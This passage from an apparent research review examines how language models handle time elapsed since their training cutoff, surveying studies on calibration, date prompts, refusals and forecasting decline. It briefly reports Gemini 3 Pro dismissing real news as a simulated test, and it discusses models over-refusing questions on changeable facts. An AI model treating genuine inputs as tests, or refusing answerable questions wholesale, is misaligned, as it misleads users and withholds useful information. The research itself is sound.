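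The behaviour still occurred in February 2026, with search switched on. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro found genuine reports about the US vice president and described them in its reasoning summary as almost certainly simulated. It took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone was testing it. In another case, it interpreted a request for the most surprising events of the year so far as a request for predictions. The final answers were nearly always sensible. People who had noticed something odd picked out these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common the behaviour was.

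A forecast can go wrong if the model finds the right article but then discounts it. An article from last week shortens the total gap only if the model treats it as real, current information. A model that treats the article as part of a hypothetical scenario might repeat its facts while still giving probabilities that reflect the world of its training data. The published traces contain no probabilities, so whether this happens is an open question.

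### What developers put in their prompts

Whether a model receives the date depends on how people access it. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) reports that Gemini gave the right date in Google's web app, but through the API, the interface for other software, it could give it only if the request included it. Anthropic explains in *System Prompts*, a page with the standing instructions for its Claude models, that its apps provide the date at the start of every conversation and that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API. Researchers usually test models through an API, so if they leave the date out, they are testing forecasts from a model that has to guess it.

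The system prompt dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. It tells the model to answer "the way a highly informed individual in May 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date, which the app fills in. On questions such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, say it may be out of date and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check. The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, from February and April 2026, contain nearly the same instructions with earlier cutoffs.

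This framing sets up the problem well, because an informed person from May who learns that it is now November knows that more than five months have passed and can consider what tends to change in that time. But the instructions cover caveats and not probabilities, leaving the model to decide how much to adjust. Their wording is the same whether the gap is two months or two years, and they apply the same caveat to a prime minister in a shaky coalition as to one who has just won a landslide.

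The Opus 5 prompt also contains a notice about one event after the cutoff, a suspension of access to two Claude models in June 2026 because of US export controls. Such a notice reduces the total gap to almost nothing for that fact but leaves it unchanged for all others. Developers sometimes need these notices even for events within the period the training data covers. According to the software developer Willison (2026), the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 had to state who was president of the United States because the model would otherwise deny it. The model's training data ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose data ran to January 2026.

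Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts what it takes to be real-world facts. The guide recommends stating that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google similarly recommends telling the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries, and adding a reminder that the year is 2025, which became out of date in January 2026.

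### Fake dates in economic forecasts

A more direct test is to change the date in a forecasting prompt and see whether the forecast changes. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) did this in *Fake Date Tests*, though for a different purpose. Economists often evaluate a model by having it "forecast" past years with an instruction to ignore everything that happened later, and the paper tests whether models can follow that instruction.

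One of their prompts sets the date to 15 May 2005 and tells the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, except the current Federal Reserve interest rate (3.0%), growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model has to forecast the interest rate one year ahead. Kimi-K2 answered 5.0%, the actual rate on 15 May 2006, and cited the pace at which the Federal Reserve had raised rates in the 1990s. One answer isn't enough to tell whether the model reached that figure by reasoning or remembered it.

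So the researchers collect many forecasts from the same prompt, then change the forecast date to long after the model's release, keeping the statistics and the 2002 knowledge limit the same. If the model obeys the limit, the two sets of forecasts should have the same distribution. A second test moves the knowledge limit up to the date of the original forecast. A difference in this test could also arise because the model has background on years within its data, such as policy debates and officials' speeches, but not on years after its release. Every model they tested failed both tests.

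The forecasts change with the date, most likely because a real date lets a model draw on what it remembers of the period and a date in the distant future does not. The change is not evidence that models allow for elapsed time. The prompt supplies fresh statistics under both dates, so the latest information on the interest rate is always about a year older than the outcome, and the uncertainty should be nearly the same. A slightly wider spread under the later date would still be correct, because someone whose knowledge ended in 2002 would have some reason to be less sure of how the Federal Reserve behaves in 2040 than in 2005.

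With a small change, the same design could test for elapsed time. A researcher would leave out the current statistics, give the model only the last interest rate in its data, and vary the date given as today's. The prediction interval for a year ahead should then widen as that date moves further from the cutoff. The researcher would need to ask for the interval itself, because the spread of repeated answers to one prompt may not match the model's stated uncertainty.

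### What to assume without a date

A model that isn't told the date can still infer that the present is later than its training cutoff, probably by a good deal, because developers need time to finish and release a model and people keep using it afterwards. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) compares the cutoff and release dates of several models. The data of GPT-5.5 was under five months old when OpenAI released it in April 2026, and that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was about sixteen months old at its release in May. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed models with cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026, about 5 to 34 months earlier.

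Suppose, then, that the time since cutoff is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 30 months. For a fact with a mean life of four years, or 48 months, the chance that it still holds after *t* months is e^(−*t*/48). The model should average this over the whole range:

(48/24) × (e^(−6/48) − e^(−30/48)) ≈ 0.69.

If the model knew the date, the right answer would be between 0.88, for a gap of 6 months, and 0.54, for a gap of 30 months. The average is almost the same as the answer for the midpoint of 18 months. Using the midpoint works less well for facts that change quickly. If a fact has a mean life of six months, the chance that it still holds is 5% at the midpoint but 9% on average, because it has a fair chance of still holding if the user asks early.

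Lacking the current date increases a model's expected error only slightly here. For the four-year fact, a model given the exact gap every time would have an expected Brier score of 0.202 over this range. A model that always answered 69% would score 0.212, and one that always answered 98%, as if nothing had changed, would score 0.294. Most of the added error comes from ignoring the passage of time, which a model can account for without the exact date.

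The calculation is even simpler for a quantity that follows a random walk, because the average variance equals the variance at the average gap. With an average gap of 18 months, a forecast two months ahead should use the variance for 18 + 2 = 20 months, which makes the interval about 3.2 times as wide as it would be with current data.

The same assumption gives an answer to "What year is it?" If the data ends in January 2026, the present falls between the end of July 2026 and the end of July 2028. The probability is 21% that it is 2026, 50% that it is 2027 and 29% that it is 2028. The best single answer is 2027, which appears in the training data only in plans and predictions. Fine-tuning on conversations from before the release would teach the model to say 2025 or 2026.

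An even spread from 6 to 30 months is only a starting point. People tend to switch to newer models, so a popular model probably gets most of its questions in the earlier part of the range. A model's estimate of its own cutoff is also often too early and needs correcting. A model whose knowledge seems to become sparse in the summer of 2025 may have data up to the following winter, and its users will be writing even later.

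The conversation may also contain clues to the date. If a user uploads a file dated twelve months after the cutoff, the gap must be at least twelve months. Averaging over the remaining range, from 12 to 30 months, lowers the chance that the four-year fact still holds from 0.69 to 0.65. A mention of an unfamiliar product or an unexpected officeholder should also lead the model to estimate a longer gap. Gemini 3 instead treated such mentions as signs of fiction.

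## Do models lower their confidence in facts that may have changed?

The simplest test of the frozen-world assumption is a question about the present, such as "Who is the minister?" Its forecast horizon is zero, so the total gap is the time since cutoff. If ministers last four years on average, a model whose data ended a year ago should, by the lapse formula, be about 78% sure that the last minister in its data is still in office. It should be almost certain that Juneau is still the capital of Alaska, whereas a model that makes the frozen-world assumption is equally sure of both facts.

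### Training with the year attached

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries whose answers depend on the year. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ..." is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. They then further trained T5, a Google language model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. The Uniform version was trained on the articles without their dates, and the Temporal version was trained with the year in front of each text, as in "year: 2014". A baseline version had extra training on Wikipedia and some TempLAMA queries, but not on the news articles.

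On TempLAMA questions about 2019 and 2020, the Temporal model scored 22.2 out of 100 and the Uniform model scored 19.8. None of the models predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The Temporal model did better only because it carried forward more of the facts that had stayed the same.

To measure confidence, the researchers took queries that a model answered correctly for 2018 and changed the year in the prompt to each year from 2019 to 2029. Each time, they recorded the log-likelihood of the 2018 answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The log-likelihood fell in every model as the year got later. In the Temporal model, it fell noticeably faster for queries with several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for those with only one. The model had apparently learned that facts that have changed before are likely to change again.

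Confidence changes in the right direction, but the test does not show whether it drops by the right amount, because Dhingra and colleagues compared the two groups of queries with each other and not with real rates of change. If a fact lapses at a constant rate, the natural logarithm of the probability that it still holds falls each year by that rate, known as the hazard rate. For a footballer who changes clubs every four years on average, the logarithm should fall by 0.25 a year, or 2.75 between 2018 and 2029.

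They also wrote 86 queries about the future, such as where the NBA All-Star Game or the Space Needle, a Seattle landmark, would be in a given year. Every answer was either one of the 200 largest American cities or one of 249 countries, so the researchers could calculate the entropy of each prediction over a fixed list. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability among the answers. It is zero if one answer has all the probability and highest if every answer has an equal share.

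The baseline's entropy was low and flat for facts that change frequently, rarely or never, as the frozen-world assumption would predict. In the Uniform and Temporal models, entropy rose with the year and was highest for facts that change frequently and lowest for those that never change. The Temporal model's entropy for facts that rarely or never change stayed almost level until 2022, then rose too.

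That late rise in uncertainty is a mistake for facts that never change, such as the location of the Space Needle. Part of it may come from year labels that the model never saw in training, rather than from an expectation of change. The researchers also note that they chose the 86 queries themselves, which may bias the selection, and that entropy depends on how many answers are possible. For example, there are more countries than cities with an American football team.

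The Uniform model's entropy rose even though the model had no year labels. About 3.9% of the sentences in the news data mention a year between 2010 and 2018, and Dhingra and colleagues think these sentences probably explain what the model learned about time.

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Mikolov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on Llama 3.2 3B, a newer model whose data ends in late 2023. The test put different dates in front of "Joe Biden is the US president" and "Donald Trump is the US president" and measured the probability of each sentence. The probabilities followed the two men's terms, and for dates after 2023 they reflect the model's extrapolation. The test covers only one office, and other results in the paper suggest that models connect events with dates loosely. The base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B was right about the year for 55% of about 8,000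 news events from 2018 to 2024. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, was right for 44%.

### Discounting by how long facts last

A developer can also correct a model's confidence afterwards, without changing the model. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tried this on 322 questions from real web searches, using the correct answers for both 2018 and 2021. The answers to 157 of them had changed. At a constant hazard rate, an answer would last about four and a half years on average, close to the minister's four.

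They tested two question-answering systems built on data from 2018. One was a version of T5 that answers without looking anything up, and the other was DPR, which searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. T5 matched 36.0% of the 2018 answers but only 17.4% of the 2021 answers, roughly what we would expect from a system that keeps giving its 2018 answers after half of them have gone out of date. T5 did not receive the date, so its confidence was the same for both years, and its expected calibration error (ECE) doubled from 0.13 to 0.26. DPR's ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.43. If a user had chosen a confidence threshold above which 55% of T5's answers were right in 2018, only 27% of the answers above it would have been right in 2021.

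To correct this, Zhang and Choi trained a separate model to predict how long a fact stays true, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens." They trained it mainly on Wikidata, a public database that gives start and end dates for many facts. Its predictions were within three years of the true duration for about 65% of the test facts, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicts the average duration.

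They tried two ways of using these predictions. The all-or-nothing rule sets the confidence to zero if the time elapsed is longer than the predicted duration, and otherwise leaves it alone. The graded rule uses a probability for each of 13 possible durations:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × chance that the fact lasts at least as long as the time elapsed.

Suppose a system is 90% sure who the minister was at its cutoff, and a year has passed. If ministers serve four years on average and the hazard rate is constant, the chance that the minister is still in office is 78%. The graded rule therefore lowers the system's confidence to 0.90 × 0.78, or 70%. The all-or-nothing rule keeps it at 90% for four years and then drops it to zero.

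The table gives the ECE and AUROC after each adjustment. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last row uses hindsight to set the confidence to zero for only the answers that had changed.

| Adjustment | T5: ECE | T5: AUROC | DPR: ECE | DPR: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
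| None | 0.265 | 0.766 | 0.433 | 0.629 |
| Same cut for every question | 0.180 | 0.757 | 0.259 | 0.627 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.185 | 0.709 | 0.268 | 0.601 |
| Graded rule | 0.131 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.654 |
| Hindsight | 0.116 | 0.749 | 0.172 | 0.708 |

The graded rule reduced ECE by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR, slightly less than the 50–60% given in the paper's introduction. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall, since lowering it by the same amount for every question, with the same total reduction, achieved 63% of the improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. The rest came from predicting which facts change. This hardly helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, as T5's AUROC stayed the same and DPR's rose only slightly. The all-or-nothing rule made that separation worse for both systems.

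Newer documents helped calibration less than the discount did. When the researchers gave DPR a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.6%, but its ECE was still 0.370. They got their best accuracy, 20.5%, by combining the two approaches. They used T5's answer when the fact had less than a 50% chance of having changed, and DPR with the new Wikipedia for the other 46% of questions.

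All of these results come from a single three-year gap and a small set of questions. The rule also ignores when a fact began. This matters a lot for fixed terms, because the rule treats a governor with one year left as if she had just taken office. It does no harm when the hazard rate is constant, since a fact's remaining life then doesn't depend on its age. Zhang and Choi add that typical durations can change, as they have for the world's tallest building.

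### Estimating how long an answer will last

Larger language models might be able to identify which facts change. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models whether the answers to questions from users of a chat assistant would stay the same over time. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and a small classifier the researchers trained for the task scored 0.906.

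The models' confidence reflected much less of this. For eleven of the models, the researchers measured uncertainty on 400 questions, half of them with changeable answers. The correlation between changeability and uncertainty ranged from 0.17 to 0.35. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) had also found differences in confidence between changeable and unchangeable facts in six models, so the effect seems real but weak. A model can apparently say that an answer will change and still give that answer with nearly as much confidence as it would give a permanent fact.

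The graded rule needs an estimate of how soon a fact is likely to change, so a yes/no judgment is not enough. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, had six models sort 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer was likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". The best model, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of questions when its prompt included examples. When neighbouring classes also counted as correct, Qwen 2.5 72B scored highest, at 81%.

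Misjudging how long a fact lasts by one class can still be a serious error. After fourteen months, a fact that lasts one year on average has a 31% chance of still holding, compared with 68% for a fact that lasts three years. The reference classes are also uncertain, because Llama 3.3 70B assigned them by majority vote over 13 attempts, not from records of how long answers lasted. Human annotators agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample of 240.

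How soon an answer will change can also depend on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table changes often during the Games and not at all between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the same question in two contexts that called for different classes. With examples in the prompt, it was right 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but it got both right for only 15% of questions. If the two answers had been independent, it would have got both right for 21%. The model seems to have a usual duration for each question and to adjust it too little when the situation changes. That would be a problem, for example, in forecasts about a government that has just lost its majority.

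### Outdated answers given with confidence

If models discounted changeable facts properly, they would tend to give outdated answers with low confidence. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They asked the models who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year, up to 2026. Entropy, which is higher when a model is less confident, averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for outdated names and 2.93 for invented ones. The models were therefore less confident in outdated answers on average, but they gave 31% of those answers with more confidence than the median correct answer.

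Among questions about years after a model's cutoff, entropy was only slightly better than chance at identifying facts that had changed, with an average AUROC of 0.53. This is possibly because the models become a little less certain about later years in general, largely regardless of the particular fact. All six models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so current large models may well do better.

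A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity found the changed facts much more reliably, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.95. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models represent whether a fact has changed since training, but a model can't represent a change that nobody could have known about at the cutoff. The classifier probably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change, such as the kind of post.

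The researchers' main evidence against this reading is a test with pairs of models. They asked both models in each pair the same questions about posts whose holder changed between the two cutoffs. In at least 97.5% of comparisons, the classifier's score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff. But each model had its own classifier, trained on labels that depend on that model's cutoff, so the classifiers may have learned which years come after that cutoff.

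A forecaster needs signs that a fact is likely to change in order to set a hazard rate, but the models do not seem to use these signs much. When the researchers removed the direction associated with such signs from Llama 2's internal activity, none of its 300 test answers changed.

Models sometimes give an outdated answer even when they have learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four base models on 8,746 handovers of posts between 2010 and 2024. Even when a model could produce the newer name from a prompt that gave a date, it preferred the older name in 4% to 10% of cases if the prompt had no date. For heads of state, the figure was between 7% and 24%. Putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

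One reason may be that older officeholders appear more often in the training text, though Hossain and colleagues tested this only indirectly. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, gives a similar explanation for the outdated answers that earlier research found in eight large models. Whatever the cause, lowering confidence to account for elapsed time cannot correct this error, so stating the date in the prompt makes sense even for facts well within the training data.

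*ViAdminShift* (2026) tests deployed models on a single event, Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. It compares units the reform changed with units it left alone, and it stores the old answers so that researchers can tell an outdated answer from an ordinary mistake. This cleanly measures whether a model has the new facts. It provides less evidence about calibration, because one political decision changed all the affected units at once.

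### Refusing to answer

Chat models often decline to answer when their knowledge may be outdated. *TiEBe* tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events from 2015 to April 2025. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022 but dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, where most models also refused significantly more often. The drop comes largely from missing training data. GPT-4.1, whose stated cutoff is nine months later than GPT-4o's, beat it by 14 percentage points over all events but by only 2 points on events before 2023.

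Refusing is often reasonable for questions like these because they ask about particular past events, and a model with no data on an event usually has no good guess. When a question asks who holds a post, however, the last known name can remain the best guess for years.

Refusals can also have causes unrelated to time. Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, refused unusually often even for events before its cutoff, and Qwen2-72B refused more often when the question was not in English. Other models fail to refuse when they should, and Pęzik and colleagues report invented answers about events long after a model's cutoff.

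Zhang and Choi also put their 322 questions to GPT-4, which declined to answer 86% of them. Half of the questions had answers that changed between 2018 and 2021, and GPT-4 declined 95% of these. It also declined about 130 questions whose answers had not changed, or 79% of that half. Its refusals still gave some information about which answers had changed, since about four in five of the questions it did answer came from the unchanged half.

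Blanket refusal of this kind gives no probability, so it is not calibration. The user gets the same response whether the last known answer has a 90% or a 10% chance of still being true. On a yes/no question such as "Is she still the minister?", a refusal is no more useful to the user than an answer of 50%, although the correct probability would score much better than 50% in the first months after the cutoff.

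A good refusal policy needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model should answer only if its last known name is at least 80% likely to be current. If it is certain who held each post at the cutoff and the hazard rates are constant, the lapse formula gives the time when it should stop answering. That time is 4 months after the cutoff for a football coach with an average tenure of 18 months, nearly 11 months for the minister, and 32 months for a judge who serves twelve years on average. A model that starts refusing all such questions at its cutoff stops too early in all three cases. Giving the last known name with a probability and the date of the information would be more useful.

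Benchmarks can reward models for abstaining too often on facts that may have changed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions whose answers changed after the most recent cutoff among the models tested, and it counts abstention as the right response. An answer with a suitable caveat can count as abstention. The researchers chose these questions knowing that the answers had changed, but a model's training data cannot show which of two similar ministers has resigned since its cutoff. The easiest way for a model to abstain on every changed fact is therefore to abstain on every fact that could change. The benchmark also measures how often models abstain when they should not, which partly guards against this.

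On these questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less. Training models to reason step by step also reduced abstention, by 24% on average across all the benchmark's categories, most of which don't involve time. The reasoning models often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty.

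## Does forecasting accuracy fall with time since the cutoff?

A model's accuracy on questions about dated events can fall in two ways after its training cutoff. It should drop suddenly at the cutoff, because the model may have learned the outcomes of earlier events in training but has to forecast later ones. It should then keep falling gradually, because the model's background information gets older every month. Only the slope of this gradual decline shows how fast uncertainty should grow, since the sudden drop would occur even if old information were as useful for forecasting as recent information.

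Accuracy could fall quickly after the cutoff. If ministers last four years on average, the last one named in a model's training data is still in office 78% of the time one year after the cutoff and 61% of the time after two. Studies of forecasting questions have found anything from a marked decline in accuracy to no decline.

### The jump at the cutoff

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can forecast past events while ignoring what they know about them. Eliseev and Seleznev tested this with economic data, while Li, Wang and colleagues gave nine models about 470 yes/no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' cutoffs ran from April 2024 to January 2025. The prompt told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023, when none of the questions had resolved.

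GPT-5.1's Brier score rose (got worse) by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. If the models had obeyed the instruction, their scores would have been about the same before and after their cutoffs. The instruction closed only about half of the average gap between earlier and later questions, so these increases would probably be larger without it.

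The jumps come at a different date for each model, so harder questions cannot explain them. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fall after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions from after their cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was ahead only where it could have seen the answers. Human forecasters on Metaculus found the earlier and later questions about equally hard. In the first two weeks of each question, the community scored 0.232 on those that resolved before all nine cutoffs and 0.243 on those that resolved after them.

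Li and colleagues do not estimate how accuracy changes with time after the cutoff, and accuracy on their questions may already be too low to fall much further. The models' average Brier score on the later questions was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an evaluator can overrate a model by ignoring the jump. Its benchmark has 345 questions, 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and the rest from news articles. About 69% are yes/no questions, and the others ask for a choice, a quantity or a date. In the simplest condition, models answered 120 of these questions without searching. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is August 2025, got 69.2% right. Its accuracy was 52.7% on the 55 questions that opened after its cutoff, which implies about 83% on the 65 that opened earlier. Removing the questions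 that opened before GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023 left its accuracy at 53%, because there were only two.

Some of GPT-5.4's 30-point difference may not come from memory. Most of the benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, so some of the 65 were probably still open in August 2025, and the model could not have memorised their answers. Questions that opened early also tended to have long horizons, which may have made them easier. For example, "no" is usually the correct answer to whether something dramatic will happen by the end of the year.

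Chi and colleagues also plot each model's accuracy against the date on which the questions opened. Accuracy falls after the cutoff in these plots, but the curves are smoothed averages of small samples, and the researchers warn against reading them month by month. Comparing models after the removal is also risky, because each model is left with different questions. Gemini 3 Pro, with a cutoff of January 2025, got 66.7% of its remaining 108 questions right. That is a higher share than GPT-5.4 got right of its remaining 55, but it does not show that older training data is an advantage.

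### A five-year decline on news questions

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, looked for a trend over a much longer period. For their benchmark, Daily Oracle, GPT-4 or GPT-4o used six news articles a day to write questions that nobody should have been able to answer for certain before the article came out. For each article, the model wrote two true/false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. One multiple-choice question was which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024. After filtering, the researchers had 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

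Eight models answered without search. Between the start and end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the multiple-choice results for the five models with known cutoffs.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
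| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

Dai and colleagues describe a gradual decline in accuracy before the cutoff and a steeper one after it. Across the five models and two question types, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of ten cases. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 4.2% per year before its cutoff and 18.5% per year after it, relative to the previous year's accuracy. On true/false questions, it fell by 5.8% per year before the cutoff and 2.0% per year after it.

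Much of the steepening could also come from the sudden drop at the cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 had less than a year of questions after their cutoffs, so their year-on-year changes presumably compare months after the cutoff with months before it. The researchers' charts use a five-month moving average, which makes a sudden drop look like a five-month decline. They also fit a straight line to each model's accuracy and refit it every month. Llama 3's line fell by about 0.06 points a month when fitted at its cutoff and by 0.13 when fitted at the end of 2023. But such a line can keep getting steeper for months after a single drop, as low scores accumulate at its end.

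GPT-4's yearly accuracy figures are consistent with a single drop at the training cutoff and no gradual decline. If the model kept its 2022 accuracy of 66.8% until the cutoff in April 2023, it must have scored about 51% over the remaining eight months to average 56.4% for the year. That is almost the same as its 51.6% in 2024.

### Why the slope is hard to measure

A model's training cutoff is fixed, so as its data ages, the questions it is asked to forecast also change. If the later questions are harder, accuracy will fall even if the age of the data makes no difference. A researcher can avoid this by giving the same questions to models with different cutoffs, but models with later cutoffs are usually better in other ways too.

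Testing several models on several sets of questions solves part of the problem. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions, which come from four different years.

| Model | 2023 questions | 2024 questions | 2025 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model (data to end of 2023) | 88% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| New model (data to end of 2024) | 88% | 88% | 68% | 64% |

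The new model leads by 20 points on the 2024 questions, and most of that lead must come from its memory of 2024. Difficulty cannot explain the lead, because both models answered the same questions. General ability can explain only a little of it, because the new model leads by just 4 points on the 2025 and 2026 questions, where both models have to forecast.

The annual 4-point declines in accuracy after the cutoff are ambiguous because two explanations would produce the same table. The questions may be equally hard every year and the models equally able, while each extra year since the cutoff lowers accuracy by 4 points. Or the age of the data may have no effect, while the questions get 4 points harder every year and the new model is 4 points better than the old one.

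More models and more years would not settle the matter. Suppose that accuracy after the cutoff is

ability − difficulty − *s* × (question date − cutoff),

where *s* is the slope. The last term equals *s* × cutoff − *s* × question date. We can therefore set the slope to zero and get the same predictions by adding *s* × cutoff to each model's ability and *s* × question date to the difficulty of each set of questions. Social scientists have the same trouble separating the effects of age, birth year and calendar year. The jump escapes this problem because it comes at a different date for each model, while a change in difficulty would affect all models at once. The same is true of any bend in the curve that occurs at a fixed distance from each model's cutoff.

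To measure a steady change in accuracy with time since the cutoff, researchers need outside evidence on forecasting ability or question difficulty. They can use human forecasters with current news to measure difficulty, as Li and colleagues did. Developers could hold ability nearly constant by training two versions of a model the same way on data ending on different dates.

The Daily Oracle results show that changes in question difficulty can account for much of a drop in accuracy after the cutoff. GPT-3.5, whose cutoff was September 2021, lost 6.0 points of multiple-choice accuracy between 2021 and 2022. The other four models in the table had data covering both years, and they lost 3.7 points on average on the same questions. That leaves only about 2.4 points attributable to the cutoff, although the comparison somewhat understates its effect because the last three months of 2021 were already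 past it.

GPT-3.5 also has the longest record beyond its cutoff. From 2022 to 2024, it lost 1.3 points on multiple-choice questions and 3.3 on true/false questions. Gemma 2, whose training data covered all but the last five months of that period, lost 3.5 and 1.9 points respectively. So there is no clear sign that GPT-3.5's ageing data made it decline faster. But this compares only two models, one old and one very small, so it is weak evidence against accuracy falling with time since the cutoff.

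Dai and colleagues noticed that the decline in accuracy became steeper around September 2021 for all the models, whatever their cutoffs. They suggest this is because training datasets contain more text from before that date than after it. The question screening may also have changed at that point. GPT-3.5 checked the questions for quality until September 2024, but its training data ends in September 2021, so it judged later questions without having seen the events.

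In another test, the researchers put the article containing the answer into the prompt. Accuracy rose to around 90% for most models but still tended to fall for questions from later years. A lack of news can't explain these errors, because the answer was in the prompt. The researchers attribute them to the models' outdated representations of language and the world. But accuracy would also fall if the later questions were less clear or their articles were harder to interpret.

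### Two benchmarks without a decline

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, found no consistent link between distance from the cutoff and performance. Their benchmark has 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions, most of them yes/no and the rest about dates and quantities. They tested 13 models, from GPT-2, whose training data ends in December 2017, to OLMo-2, whose data ends in December 2023. GPT-2 correctly answered 58% of the yes/no test questions from after its cutoff. On sets that started progressively later, up to six years after the cutoff, its accuracy stayed between 59% and 62%.

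This is a weak test of whether accuracy falls with time. Each set apparently includes all test questions after its starting date, so the sets overlap and their averages cannot differ much. The models also had little forecasting skill to lose. The best, GPT-2 XL, correctly answered 67% of yes/no questions from after its cutoff. Dai and colleagues examined a collection of questions from forecasting sites, in which 61% to 64% of the true/false questions resolved "no". If the mix here is similar, a program that always answered "no" would do nearly as well as GPT-2 XL, and its accuracy would not depend on the age of any training data.

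*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 32 tasks drawn from six surveys of American households, such as predicting a family's spending, a worker's employment status or a person's stated expectations of inflation. On the numerical tasks, the average error of Claude Fable 5.1 was 12% below that of a baseline that applies the frozen-world assumption to a single household by repeating its last known value. Weak models cannot explain this small margin, because the models tested included GPT-6 Astra as well as Claude Fable 5.1.

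The researchers compared results for data released before and after 16 February 2026, which is later than most of the models' cutoffs. Because Fable 5.1's data runs to June 2026, they made a second comparison with 454 observations released from July onwards. Neither comparison showed a large systematic drop in accuracy.

There should be no jump in error at the cutoff here, because a household's answers are unlikely to appear in the training data and the models therefore have no outcomes to remember. The prompt also gives the household's recent history and the latest figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, so the gap between the model's latest information and the outcome is short however old its training data is. Some of the later data may not describe events after the cutoff, because survey organisations publish it with a delay. The New York Federal Reserve releases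 the main file of its monthly survey nine months after collection, so answers released in July 2026 would date from about October 2025, eight months before Fable 5.1's cutoff. The benchmark does suggest that a model's general understanding of how households behave lasts well, which is useful when the prompt supplies the current facts.

Huang and colleagues also found what looks like a bias toward the status quo. In one task, only about half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted continued unemployment for 94% to 100% of them. GPT-6 Astra gave the most common answer for every observation in five of the nine categorical tasks.

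This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because the task asks for a single answer. Suppose every worker has a 50% chance of staying unemployed, a 30% chance of finding a job and a 20% chance of leaving the labour force. The best single answer for all of them is "unemployed", even though it will be wrong half the time. A researcher would have to ask the model for the probability of each outcome to find out whether it underestimates change.

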